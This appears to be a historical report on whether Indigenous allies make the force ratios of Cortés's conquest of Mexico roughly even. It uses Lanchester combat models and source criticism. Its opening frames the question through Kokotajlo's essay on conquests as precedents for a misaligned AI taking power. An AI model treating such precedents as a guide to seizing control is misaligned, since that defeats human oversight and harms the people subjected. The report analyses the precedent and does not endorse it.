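# Whether allied troops make historical conquest force ratios balanced rather than lopsided

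## The dispute and the three ways of counting the sides

Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, small European expeditions conquered some of the largest states in the Americas and Asia. In the best-known case, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Most of the people who fought on the conquerors' side came from the regions under attack, a point the historian J. R. Seeley made about British India in 1883 and later historians have made about the Spanish conquests. Popular accounts nevertheless present such conquests as victories over armies a hundred or a thousand times the size of the conqueror's own. Whether the conquerors won against long odds or roughly even ones depends on how one counts the local fighters.

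The answer also matters outside military history, because writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the conquests as evidence about how large an advantage a misaligned AI would need to take power. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued from three conquests that a small force with a moderate lead in technology and cunning can occasionally overrun a large region.

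Kokotajlo's figures for Mexico show how much a force ratio, the number of fighters on one side divided by the number on the other, depends on how the sides are counted. By his figures, Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. At the final assault in May 1521, there were about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied Indigenous warriors against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztecs. If only the Spaniards are counted on Cortés's side, they were outnumbered by between 80 and 300 to one. If the allied warriors are included, the ratio ranges from 3.7 to one against him to 2.5 to one in his favour, and "about equal" is a fair description of the middle of that range. Kokotajlo himself writes that Cortés landed with "about a thousandth the troops of Tenochtitlan". He took the numbers from encyclopaedia articles and described himself as no historian, so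 they are a weak estimate of the two armies.

Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies. In the discussion beneath the essay he described the war as one of Cortés and his allies against Tenochtitlan and its allies, and the essay attributes the conquests in large part to diplomacy. The disagreement is about what a reader may infer from the thousandth. If 1,000 men beat 100,000, each of them must have been an extraordinary fighter, and the thing to explain is a *battlefield edge*, meaning how many ordinary opponents one of the conqueror's own people is worth in combat. If 100,000 beat 100,000, and 1,000 of the winners came from Spain, the fighting needs no special explanation, but we still have to explain how those 1,000 came to have the others fighting beside them and how they ended up in control. That would be a *recruitment edge*, the ability to win over, direct and keep more local fighters than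 the opponent can.

Kokotajlo offers a thought experiment that bears on the choice. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even with their better knowledge of the country. If he is right, weapons explain only part of the result. His doubt rests on intuition, though, and someone who thinks 500 armoured horsemen and gunners could have raised the same alliances will not share it.

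### Three counts

In this report, the *core force* is the conqueror's own people. The *auxiliaries* are all the local troops who fight beside them, including allies and hired soldiers.

The *core-force count* compares the core force alone with everyone who opposes it. A leader who arrives with 500 people and ends up directing 100,000 began with only the 500, and counting the rest from the start would hide his achievement in gaining command of them. This count is useful for judging how little a conqueror can start with.

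The count has two weaknesses. It compares part of one army with the whole of the other, although many of the defenders were fighting the auxiliaries. It also assumes that the core force was in command, and for Mexico much of the evidence for that comes from Cortés. According to the Mexican historian Federico Navarrete (2021), Cortés claimed that the Indigenous fighters always acted under his orders because they had already become subjects of the Spanish king and owed him obedience. This version served Cortés because it let him present the Aztecs' war against him as the treason of a vassal. Navarrete notes that Cortés concealed the Spanish massacre of unarmed civilians that had set off the war. In the University of Texas Libraries' online exhibit *Invasion of Mexico*, by contrast, the leaders of Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four city-states that was perhaps Cortés's strongest supporter, understood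 what the newcomers intended and used them to further local interests. On that account, the Tlaxcalans could be counted as the core force and the Spaniards as auxiliaries.

The *coalition count* assigns every fighter to the side he fights for, regardless of his motives or who commands him. A Tlaxcalan fighting the Aztecs, for example, counts on the Spanish side. This is the only one of the three counts that describes the battle, so only it can support a conclusion about how well anyone fought. Its drawback is that it treats the coalition as a single party with a single stake in victory, even though one small partner took most of the gains.

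That complaint leads to the *outcome count*, which counts the allied troops with the defenders because their people also ended up under the conqueror's rule. Kokotajlo records that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and asserted control over the whole region. This count therefore suits the question of how many people a small group can end up ruling. Adding the allied warriors to the Aztec ones gives, on Kokotajlo's figures for 1521, 1,000 Spaniards against 160,000 to 500,000 warriors. His numbers reach a full thousand to one only under this count, when the landing party of 500 is compared with the highest estimates for both the allied and the Aztec armies. Against the Aztec warriors alone, the 500 faced odds of between 160 and 600 to one.

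The allies had reasons to expect another outcome. According to a post on the Oxford University Press blog (2021), a dominant city-state, even an imperial capital like Tenochtitlan, built its power through alliances and conquests and taxed its subjects, but largely left their politics, religion and economies alone. The direct rule that Spain was beginning to impose was different. A city that helped the Spaniards in 1521 could reasonably believe it was exchanging a bad overlord for a better one, or for none. The outcome count thus relies on knowledge that nobody fighting on the causeways had. It measures a political result that took years to unfold, and it is useless for judging combat because it counts men who died fighting for Cortés as his enemies.

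### Allies, levies, hired soldiers and neutrals

The auxiliaries include allies, levies and mercenaries. An *ally* has his own leaders and aims, and can go home, as some of the city-states that joined Cortés did, according to Kokotajlo. A *levy* serves because a ruler with a claim on his community demands troops. Cortés's legal fiction turned allies into levies. A *mercenary* serves for pay, like the Indian troops of the East India Company, and stays loyal for about as long as the money lasts. Each adds one fighter to the coalition count, but they are different evidence about the recruitment edge, since persuading an independent city to risk its army takes a different skill from collecting taxes and paying wages on time.

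Kokotajlo also mentions city-states that tried to stay neutral. Neutrals belong on neither side of a coalition count, but they matter if the defender could otherwise have called them up. Suppose 100,000 defenders face a coalition of 81,000, a ratio of 1.23 to one. If 10,000 of the defenders' men stay neutral, the ratio falls to 1.11. If the same 10,000 change sides, the coalition has a slight majority, 91,000 against 90,000. Defection has a larger effect because it shrinks one side and enlarges the other, but a conqueror who cannot win people over may still gain a good deal by persuading them to stay neutral.

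The last distinction is between troops *present* and troops *engaged*. An army of 100,000 does not fight all at once. On a narrow front most of the men stand behind the line, and many on the rolls carry supplies, build, or guard the road home. A source that gives the number present on one side and the number engaged on the other produces a lopsided ratio simply by counting the two sides differently. The same happens when a writer compares a small expedition, whose members are all listed by name, with a round figure for all the warriors an empire could have mustered.

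### From a force ratio to a battlefield edge

Estimating troop quality from numbers requires a rule for how the two trade off in a fight. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the standard rules around the time of the First World War. M. Osipov independently arrived at similar equations in Russia.

The mathematician Niall MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the version for aimed fire. Red has R units and Green has G. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so that

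dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Multiplying the first equation by rR and the second by gG makes their right-hand sides identical, so the difference rR² − gG² never changes during the battle. If it starts positive, Green must reach zero first and Red wins. This is the *square law*: a side's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. The number is squared because an extra soldier both adds to the killing and gives the enemy one more man to kill. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts (2008)* states that an army must therefore be four times as effective as an enemy twice its size to hold it off.

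In hand-to-hand fighting, a swordsman can fight only the man in front of him while the rest of the enemy wait their turn, so a surplus of men does not speed up the killing. Losses on the two sides then stay in a fixed proportion, and rR − gG stays constant. This is the *linear law*, under which fighting strength equals effectiveness times the number of soldiers. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations (2019)* interprets it as a series of one-on-one duels under "ancient conditions". *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare (2021)* notes that a few more soldiers easily make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear law.

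Recent work keeps this division. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule (2025)* assigns a linear law to combat with cold weapons and the square law to direct fire. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields (2026)* lists an exponent of 2 for the classical model, 1 for guerrilla war, and, in mixed cases, 2 for one side and 1 for the other.

Sixteenth-century armies fought mainly with hand weapons, which suggests the linear law, though they also had bows, slings, crossbows and some cannon. MacKay gives a further reason to prefer the linear law when a small, superior force meets a very large one. The small force has targets everywhere, but the large force cannot bring all its soldiers within reach of the enemy, so most of them go unused. Even with aimed fire, the early stages of such a battle may follow the linear law, and the small force can do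 well in a battle it would lose under the square law. It may still lose the later stages, when the large force's numbers begin to matter.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a core force of S = 1,000 meets B = 100,000 defenders. The battlefield edge is measured by q, the rate at which a core soldier kills relative to an ordinary defender. Without allies, the linear law requires qS = B for an even fight, so q = 100. The square law requires qS² = B², so q = 10,000. It is implausible that a Spanish infantryman killed at 10,000 times the Aztec rate, which suggests that something is missing from the count.

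Now add T allies, each exactly as good as a defender. Under the linear law the condition becomes qS + T = B. For the square law one needs a formula for mixed forces, which MacKay supplies. He assumes that losses fall evenly, so that core troops and allies die in proportion to their numbers. The strength of the mixed army is then its average effectiveness times the square of its total size, and the condition for an even fight is

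(qS + T)(S + T) = B².

With 80,000 allies, the linear law gives q = 20. The square law gives (1,000q + 80,000) × 81,000 = 10,000,000,000, so q is about 43.

| Allies | Defenders per attacker (coalition count) | Edge needed, linear law | Edge needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 1.96 | 50 | 146 |
| 80,000 | 1.23 | 20 | 43 |
| 90,000 | 1.10 | 10 | 20 |
| 99,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
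| 120,000 | 0.83 | none | none |

With 99,000 allies, the two armies are equal in size, and the core soldiers don't need to be better than anyone else. With 120,000, the allies could win without the core soldiers.

In the lower half of the table, the required edge drops from 20 or 43, depending on the law, to 1 as the number of allies rises from 80,000 to 99,000, a difference of less than a quarter. Historians rarely know the size of a premodern army to within a quarter, and Kokotajlo's range for the allies at Tenochtitlan spans a factor of two and a half. In the same equations, his figures of 80,000 allies and 300,000 defenders require each Spaniard to have had an edge of 220 under the linear law and about 1,000 under the square law. With 200,000 allies and 80,000 defenders, the Spaniards need not have contributed anything. The number of allies is too uncertain for the force ratio to show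 how good the core force was, and a better choice between the two laws would not change that.

The edge needed for an even fight also depends heavily on the assumption that losses fall evenly across the core force and its allies. With 80,000 allies and the square law, that assumption gives an edge of 43. The edge falls to about 22 if the defenders kill all the allies before any of the core troops, as they might if the core troops wore steel and stood behind. If the core force leads every charge and dies first, the edge rises to about 3,440, more than a hundred times as high, because the side loses its best killing power early in the battle.

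The calculation gives the *smallest* edge per soldier consistent with victory. If a coalition with 120,000 allies won, its core troops needed no edge, but they may still have had a large one. A coalition count near parity removes the argument that each conqueror must have been worth a hundred men, but it doesn't show that each was worth only one. Showing that would take other evidence, above all from battles the core force fought alone, with losses recorded on both sides.

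### What Lanchester's laws leave out

The equations describe two forces that kill each other at fixed rates until one is gone. MacKay calls this constant, tactically blind slaughter and reports that it fits the data from real battles rather poorly. Analysts who fit the exponents to particular battles find that the best values vary enormously. D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7, less steeply than under either law. In the invented example without allies, that exponent would reduce the required edge to about 25. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre (2021)* observes that even models of mixed forces still represent unmitigated attrition.

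Terrain is the first omission that matters for the conquests. A causeway, a wall or a mountain pass limits how many men can fight at once, so fewer troops may be engaged than are present. MacKay shows how much this can matter even under the square law. Green has half as many units as Red, each three times as effective, and loses if it meets all of Red together. If Green can fight Red in two equal halves, one at a time, it destroys both and keeps nearly 60 percent of its own force. Anyone who knew only the totals and the result would conclude that Green's soldiers were at least four times as good as Red's, when they were three times as good and the terrain accounted for the rest.

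The equations also omit morale, surprise and supply. Real armies usually break before they are destroyed, often after modest losses, and a force that runs when its commander falls can lose to one it could have beaten by fighting on. Surprise has a similar effect, since men who do not expect a fight kill nobody in its first minutes. In the equations, both would appear as a huge value of q, even though neither reflects the attackers' skill with their weapons. Supply acts more slowly. A city without food or water loses defenders without any fighting, and an army that depends on its allies for food may have to disband without a battle.

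Finally, *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* states that the basic model treats the two armies as isolated systems without reinforcements. In Mexico, however, both coalitions gained and lost members throughout the war. The model fixes the number of allies before the fighting starts, so q cannot reflect an advantage in recruiting them.

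## Mexico, 1519–1521: the Spaniards and their Indigenous allies at Tenochtitlan

Cortés had a few hundred local fighters with him in September 1519, tens of thousands or more in May 1521 and, if a Spanish eyewitness is right, fewer than 200 for part of July 1521. Over the same period, the Spaniards numbered between about 300 and 1,300 and used the same kinds of weapons throughout. Comparing the stages of the war therefore gives some idea of what the Spaniards could do with a lot of help and with very little, although the terrain, the enemy and the health of both sides also changed.

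### Where the numbers come from

Cortés supplied most of the figures in letters to the emperor Charles V, whose approval he badly needed. The governor of Cuba had sent him to explore and trade, but he founded a town on the coast, appointed its council and had the council authorise a march inland. According to a May 2007 *Military History* article on HistoryNet, the conquistadors exaggerated their deeds and the obstacles they had faced because they hoped for land and money from the crown. In *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, Joshua Rapp Learn quotes the archaeologist David Carballo as calling the Spanish accounts "just Spanish men aggrandizing their own story".

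Another, more ordinary problem with the figures for 1519 is that Cortés described that September's battles from memory, more than a year later. He dated *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* 30 October 1520, and he mentions in it that he lost all his papers in a recent disaster, apparently the flight from Tenochtitlan.

Cortés also had a motive to overstate the number of his allies. He presented them as the emperor's vassals, so a huge allied army reflected well on him as long as he seemed to command it. Ordinary conquistadors, who competed with the allies for rewards, had more reason to play them down. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who fought in the siege and wrote *The Memoirs of the Conquistador Bernal Diaz del Castillo* decades later, often gives lower figures than Cortés.

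After the conquest, the allied towns petitioned the crown for lower tribute and other privileges, citing their service in the war. In 1560 the council of Huexotzinco, a city-state near Tlaxcala, told Philip II that it had served the Spaniards more faithfully than the Tlaxcalans had. Petitioners had reason to exaggerate the number of men their town had sent and to leave out any early resistance. Cortés would have disagreed with them about who led the allies, but he also had reasons to exaggerate their numbers.

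### September 1519: the Spaniards almost alone

Cortés marched inland with 15 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers. In his account of the fighting against Tlaxcala, he also mentions 400 warriors from Cempoala, a Totonac city that wanted protection from the Aztecs, and 300 from a town whose ruler had called himself a vassal of Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor. He puts the Tlaxcalans at four or five thousand in the first clash, more than 100,000 the next day and more than 149,000 the day after that. According to HistoryNet, 300 Spaniards, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters faced about 3,000 Tlaxcalans in the first ambush.

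Cortés's highest figure gives a core-force count of about 470 to one and a coalition count of about 147 to one. Díaz remembered 50,000 attackers in what seems to be the same battle, which would lower the counts to about 159 and 49. The smaller figures for the first ambush give 10 and 8.6. The outcome count barely differs from the core-force count at this stage because there were so few auxiliaries to move to the other side.

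The figure of 149,000 is hard to reconcile with Cortés's report, in the same letter, that Tlaxcala had 500,000 inhabitants. If a quarter of them were men of fighting age, he would have had to face all 125,000 of those men and 24,000 others. Tlaxcala was allied with Huexotzinco at the time, but Huexotzinco could hardly have supplied enough men to make up for all the farmers and porters who stayed at home.

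The Spaniards also claimed to have killed 20 or 25 Tlaxcalans for every man they lost. This is an *exchange ratio*, enemy losses divided by own losses. At a ratio of 25, a force of 300 would kill 7,500 by the time it lost its last man. That would be more than enough to defeat 3,000 attackers, but it would defeat 50,000 only if most of them never reached the fighting or gave up early.

Cortés reported that his men suffered nothing worse than fatigue and hunger in the largest battles. According to HistoryNet, 50 of the 300 were dead by the end and most of the others were wounded. The deaths the article mentions in the daytime battles add up to only about three, so most of the 50 must have died in the night attack that followed, or of wounds and illness. The Spaniards had held the Tlaxcalans off mainly with missiles. Half the crossbowmen and gunners reloaded while the best shots fired, and in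 daylight this kept the attackers too far away to use their own bows, slings and spear-throwers effectively. The Tlaxcalans then attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not see far enough to use their longer range, but a cavalry charge broke up the assault.

The Spaniards could not have continued like this for long. The article estimates that an hour of hard fighting with every weapon in use consumed between 400 and 700 pounds of bolts, shot and powder. If half the 200 porters carried ammunition, at 50 pounds each, the expedition had enough for seven to twelve hours of such fighting. The other half could carry about 5,000 pounds of maize, which would last less than five days for 550 people who each ate more than two pounds a day. Cortés had been able to resupply at friendly towns on the way, but in Tlaxcala he had to raid for food.

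Cortés's own letter reports victories but leaves little doubt that he was in trouble. He admits that nearly everyone was afraid, and that he overheard his men calling him a madman and planning to return to the coast without him. He was trying to impress the emperor, so he had no obvious reason to invent this.

In these battles, a few hundred men held out for days against a trained army that outnumbered them several times over, even on the low estimates. That is good evidence of a battlefield advantage but poor evidence that the advantage was enough for conquest, since the Tlaxcalans could replace their losses and the Spaniards couldn't. According to the article, a brief encirclement would have defeated Cortés without another attack.

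### Why Tlaxcala made an ally of him

Tlaxcala stopped fighting, and according to Cortés, its leaders told him that they had used all their strength, day and night, to avoid becoming anyone's subjects, but now preferred submission to the destruction of their homes and families. Cortés had already been burning undefended villages before dawn, and he had cut off the hands of about fifty men he took for spies.

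The Tlaxcalans gave another motive in the same speech, saying that Moctezuma and his ancestors had hemmed them in on all sides and left them without salt or cotton. HistoryNet makes this their main reason for siding with Cortés. The Aztecs had been at war with Tlaxcala for nearly six decades, were taking or winning over its allies one by one, and would have conquered it within perhaps twenty years. The Tlaxcalans had just seen what Cortés's weapons did to a battle line, and those weapons might prevent the conquest, whereas killing him would not.

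Internal politics also helped end the fighting. Xicoténcatl the Elder, one of the four kings who jointly ruled the confederacy, had argued for fighting, and his son commanded the army. His rival Maxixcatl stood to gain if the war went badly, and after several days of heavy losses the council sided with him. The younger Xicoténcatl at first ignored the order to stop, and stopped fighting only when Maxixcatl withdrew his troops.

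Cortés was partly responsible for this alliance. He had sent Cempoalan envoys ahead, he had kept his force alive, and he at once began playing Tlaxcala off against Moctezuma's ambassadors, who were in his camp during the war. Each side warned him against the other. He writes that he was pleased to see their "want of harmony", thanked both in private and let each believe he preferred it. But he hadn't created the quarrel, and the Cempoalans had told him about it and persuaded him to take the road through Tlaxcala. It was also up to Tlaxcala whether to offer an alliance. At this point, his advantage in recruiting allies was largely that he was a useful outsider in a region where many people wanted one.

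Between 10,000 and 20,000 Tlaxcalan warriors then joined about 500 Spaniards, according to Carballo in Learn's article. The coalition that entered Tenochtitlan as Moctezuma's guests in November 1519 was already overwhelmingly Indigenous.

### The flight from the city and Otumba, mid-1520

The Spaniards stayed in Tenochtitlan for about eight months and held Moctezuma captive. In the spring of 1520 Cortés left to deal with Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He beat Narváez in a surprise attack and persuaded the survivors to join him, which gave him his largest Spanish reinforcement. While Cortés was away, the Spaniards in the city massacred Aztec nobles at the Great Temple, and the population rose against them.

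On the night of 30 June 1520, the coalition tried to slip out of Tenochtitlan along a causeway. Common estimates give it between 1,000 and 2,000 Spaniards and about 12,000 Tlaxcalans, against 20,000 Aztec warriors with more in reserve. If there were 1,300 Spaniards, the core-force count is 15 to one, the coalition count is 1.5 to one and the outcome count is about 25 to one. The Aztecs killed or captured between 800 and 1,200 Spaniards and around 4,000 Tlaxcalans. It was the worst Spanish defeat of the war, although the Spanish force was the largest so far, with 96 horses and some 160 crossbows and firearms, and the odds were far better than in September 1519. Horses and guns were nearly useless in the dark on a narrow road over water.

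A week later the survivors met an Aztec army on the open plain of Otumba. Estimates put the forces at about 600 Spaniards and 800 Tlaxcalans against 10,000 to 20,000 Aztecs. The Aztecs therefore outnumbered the Spanish core force by between 17 and 33 to one, and still outnumbered the whole coalition by between 7 and 14 to one. The Spaniards had no cannon and only a handful of crossbows and firearms, but they won after Cortés and a few horsemen rode down the Aztec commander and took his standard.

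The standard mattered because, according to HistoryNet, Mesoamerican armies could not hear orders over the noise of battle and followed tall feather insignia on their leaders' backs. Horsemen on level ground could reach such a leader quickly, and no one in Mexico had a comparable way to reach them. Otumba is probably the best evidence of any battle in the war for the Spaniards' battlefield edge, but it shows a large army losing its command and breaking up, not each Spaniard outfighting twenty or thirty men.

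The victory got them as far as Tlaxcala. *Spaniards Learn That the Tlaxcalans Continue to Support Them* (Nancy Fitch, 2004) reproduces Díaz's description of the army at that point: 440 men, all wounded, with twenty horses, twelve crossbowmen, seven musketeers and no powder. Díaz adds that they could not be sure the Tlaxcalans were still loyal. If Tlaxcala had turned on them, the expedition probably could not have survived.

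The Aztecs also sought allies. According to Carlos Brokmann, in *Estrategia y poderío militar en la Cuenca de México*, they offered tribute reductions and other gifts to hold their alliances together and tried to form new ones with the Tlaxcalans and the Purépecha kingdom of Michoacán. He attributes their failure to old grievances, doubt that the Aztecs would keep their promises, and probably a sense that the opposing coalition was growing stronger. Decades of taking tribute from their neighbours made it harder for the Aztecs to recruit than for their opponents.

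### Building the coalition, 1520–1521

During the following months the allies attacked the cities that still supported Tenochtitlan. Brokmann, citing Díaz, says leading Tlaxcalan warriors advised isolating the capital first instead of making another frontal assault. In his view, the numerical balance tipped against the Aztecs when Texcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the empire together, defected.

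In an episode from his *Third Letter*, Cortés contributed to this process by acting as a common partner for Indigenous groups whose quarrel he had no part in. Envoys from Chalco, on the lakes, asked him for Spanish troops. He had none to spare and told them to ask Huexotzinco and a neighbouring province for help, but the Chalcans were uneasy because they belonged to a different party from those provinces and had old differences with them. Messengers from the two provinces, which had kept watchmen on the hills to look for the smoke of war, then happened to arrive with an offer of warriors. Cortés brought the envoys and messengers together, reminded them that they were all vassals of the emperor and had them agree to help each other. The troops were not his, and Huexotzinco had volunteered without his asking.

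Cortés was also careful, as he needed to be, not to offend his allies' pride. When the Tlaxcalans carried the timbers for his thirteen ships to Texcoco, the shipbuilders moved the Tlaxcalan commander, Chichimecatecle, from the front of the column to the rear, which he took as an insult. He finally agreed to the move on condition that no Spaniards march with him.

### Counting the siege

On 28 April 1521 Cortés reviewed 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers and more than 700 other foot soldiers. He then assigned allied warriors to three divisions: more than 25,000 to Pedro de Alvarado, more than 20,000 to Cristóbal de Olid and more than 30,000 to Gonzalo de Sandoval. That makes at least 75,000 auxiliaries for about 900 Spaniards. The *Third Letter* is inconsistent about these numbers, and a few pages later it gives Sandoval more than 35,000 or 40,000 allies.

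Díaz, who served under Alvarado, gives each division about 8,000 allies, or some 24,000 in all. Brokmann estimates the whole coalition at 200,000 to 300,000 and cites Spanish chroniclers who counted 100,000 to 150,000 Tlaxcalans alone. His later essay, *Impacto militar de la caída de Tenochtitlan*, repeats the coalition estimate and gives 200 to 300 Indigenous warriors for each Spaniard, but it also puts the Spaniards at 1,500, which would mean 133 to 200 warriors for each. The largest estimate of the allies is therefore about twelve times the smallest.

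A common estimate for the defenders is 80,000 warriors. Brokmann puts the city's population at 200,000 to 400,000, of whom perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 would have been men of fighting age, so 80,000 is at least possible. The top of Kokotajlo's range, 300,000, would have required a very large number of warriors from outside the city, when the allies had already taken or ruined many of the cities that might have sent them.

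| Stage | Spaniards | Auxiliaries | Opponents | Core-force count | Coalition count | Outcome count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, first ambush | 300 | 50 | 3,000 | 10 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Tlaxcala, highest claim | 315 | 700 | 149,000 | 473 | 147 | 475 |
| Flight from the city | 1,300 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 15 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Otumba | 600 | 800 | 10,000–20,000 | 17–33 | 7–14 | 18–35 |
| Siege, lowest allied figure | 900 | 24,000 | 80,000 | 89 | 3.2 | 116 |
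| Siege, Cortés's allied figure | 900 | 75,000 | 80,000 | 89 | 1.05 | 172 |
| Siege, highest allied figures | 1,000 | 199,000–299,000 | 80,000 | 80 | 0.27–0.40 | 279–379 |

Depending on which count of the allies is used, the Aztecs outnumbered the besiegers three to one, matched them, or were outnumbered almost four to one. Brokmann is confident that the attackers outnumbered the Aztecs from April or May onwards. His total relies heavily on the chroniclers, so "roughly even or better for the attackers" seems a safer reading. Even the coalition count least favourable to the attackers gives three opponents per attacker, far fewer than the 89 per attacker when only the core force is counted.

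### Who did what

The Spaniards and their allies had different roles in battle, and each depended on the other. According to HistoryNet, when Mesoamerican armies fought each other, both sides had the same weapons, and the larger one usually won by extending its line past the enemy's and turning the flank. Breaking through the middle was very difficult. Spanish crossbows, muskets and light cannon could do it, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit the gap, so the Tlaxcalans poured through behind them. The Aztecs attacked Indigenous formations without hesitation, so the allies sometimes hid a few Spaniards in local dress among their own men until the Aztecs had committed to an attack.

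Horses played a similar role wherever they could run. Cortés writes in the *Third Letter* that the horsemen "in reality sustained the war", and he repeatedly ordered his captains to fill every gap in a causeway before moving on, so that the cavalry could get in and out. Alvarado once ignored this order and crossed water some nine feet deep with forty or fifty Spaniards and a few allies. The Aztecs saw that the horses couldn't follow and drove the men back into the water. The allies did most of the heavy labour of filling the gaps.

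Thirteen brigantines, small sailing ships, blockaded the lake. They carried 300 of the 900 Spaniards, and Cortés commanded them himself over his officers' objections. In the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines*, he calls them "the key of the whole war". The ships broke up fleets of war canoes, protected the columns on the causeways and cut off food. Olid and Alvarado had already cut the aqueduct.

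The Spaniards supplied the ships' design and guns, but depended on their allies for almost everything else. According to the *Third Letter*, 8,000 men carried the timbers about eighteen leagues from Tlaxcala, while more than 20,000 warriors guarded them and another 2,000 men carried food. The column took six hours to enter Texcoco. More than 8,000 local labourers then worked every day for fifty days, about 400,000 days of labour, on a canal to float the ships to the lake. Carballo points out in Learn's article that Cortés could not have launched the ships without Texcoco's cooperation.

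The anthropologist Eric Wolf, quoted by Omar Kusturica (2014) in a mailing-list discussion of the siege, adds that the allies also did less visible work. They manned the canoes that covered the ships, supplied and cooked the army's food, kept open the route to the coast and policed the districts that had already fallen. A count of the coalition's warriors leaves out this work. If the Spaniards had had to do it themselves, few would have been free to fight.

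### What happened when the allies left

Indigenous allies joined and left the besiegers as the war went well or badly. After the first attacks reached the centre of the city, Xochimilco and some Otomí villages came over to the besiegers and, as Cortés tells it in Fitch's *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (2004), apologised for their delay. On 30 June 1521, the besiegers lost a major battle.

Cortés sent three columns towards the market of Tlatelolco, in the north of the city. The first had 70 Spanish foot soldiers and 15,000 to 20,000 allies. The second had 80 Spanish foot soldiers and more than 10,000 allies. The third, which Cortés led, had 100 Spanish foot soldiers and what he calls an infinite number of allies. The Aztecs fell back and drew the columns in. The leading column had crossed a channel ten paces wide on a loose fill of wood, reeds and maize stalks. When the Aztecs counter-attacked,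 the fill gave way. Some men drowned, and warriors in canoes captured others. Several Aztecs seized Cortés, but his men pulled him free.

Chroniclers report that the Aztecs captured between 40 and 66 Spaniards, all of whom they sacrificed, and killed or captured about 2,000 allies. If most of those Spaniards came from the three columns, the columns lost roughly a fifth of their Spanish infantry and at most 8 percent of the allies. Losses here fell more heavily on the Spaniards, contrary to the assumption of even losses in the worked example for mixed armies. This fits the picture of Spaniards at the front of the attack, though the Aztecs also prized them as captives.

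Most of the allies then went home. According to Díaz, as quoted by one of Kusturica's correspondents, about 40 stayed in Cortés's camp, 50 in Sandoval's and 80 in Alvarado's. Those who remained explained that the others feared the prophecies of the Aztec priests, had seen many Spaniards die and had lost more than 1,200 men of their own. They also remembered a warning from the younger Xicoténcatl, whom Cortés had hanged for desertion before the siege, that the Aztecs would kill them all sooner or later. Meanwhile Cuauhtémoc, the Aztec ruler, was sending pieces of dead Spaniards to the cities that had deserted him, to persuade them to return.

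By Díaz's figures, fewer than 900 Spaniards and 170 allies now faced the city. The two sides had been about even, but if even half of the 80,000 defenders could still fight, they now outnumbered the coalition by about 40 to one.

The Spaniards survived. For several days they made no assaults and defended their camps with cannon that fired down the causeways and brigantines on either side. Díaz reports that Suchel, a Texcocan prince who had stayed, urged Cortés to stop attacking and let hunger and thirst weaken the city, which Díaz claims many Spanish soldiers had also been advising. The crews found that in a good wind, with hard rowing, they could break through the stakes the Aztecs had planted in the lake bed, and from then on the ships controlled the water. Cortés even sent two detachments out of the valley to defend allied towns against cities still loyal to the Aztecs, and both won. But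 the siege made little progress until the allies saw that the war wasn't lost and came back.

Lawrence Helm, a participant in the mailing-list discussion, thought the desertion weakened the idea that Cortés won with an overwhelming force. He was partly right, since for a time Cortés had no such force and held on anyway. But the Spaniards could blockade the city only because tens of thousands of allies had built and launched the ships. Months of joint fighting had also cut the city off before the allies left, and most of them went home rather than joining the Aztecs. If the lakeside towns had changed sides and closed the road to the coast, the Spaniards would have been close to their position of September 1519, with limited powder and no secure supply of food. The evidence also depends heavily on Díaz, and his figure of 170 looks too exact for one he wrote down decades later.

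With that caution, the weeks after 30 June suggest that by 1521 the Spaniards could defend fortified positions, hold the lake and win a field battle with little help, but they could not take the city street by street without many more people.

### How historians divide the explanation

In *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, the military historian Ross Hassig treats the war as a largely Indigenous conflict in which the Spaniards were one party, effective because local states used them. The HistoryNet article, which recommends his books, even calls the conquest "a Tlaxcaltec victory for which the Spaniards took credit". Brokmann similarly argues that the allies saw themselves as the real victors in August 1521 and expected land and tribute to be redistributed in the usual Mesoamerican way.

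Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* supports this view by comparing highland Guatemala with Yucatán. The Spaniards routinely looked for local allies everywhere they went. Alvarado arrived in highland Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of Nahua warriors from central Mexico and exploited a rivalry between two major Maya groups. In Yucatán the Spaniards found only small, unreliable partners, and they never controlled the whole peninsula. They had steel and horses in both places, so weapons don't easily explain the difference. Geography and the lack of a single capital to capture may explain part of it.

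Wolf takes a middle position. In the passage Kusturica quotes, he writes that Spanish guns and cavalry would have been "impotent" without the Tlaxcalans and Texcocans. But he also writes that Spanish equipment and tactics "carried the day", while Indigenous help "determined the outcome of the war". He seems to mean that the Spaniards won battles with their weapons but needed their allies to turn those victories into a conquest.

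The historian Camilla Townsend puts more weight on technology. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she rejects the old story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, but argues that historians should not also play down the material gap. Steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships gave the Spaniards real power, and the people of Mexico understood this. On this view, the alliances partly resulted from the gap, because people joined the side whose weapons they had seen and whose ships might bring more men.

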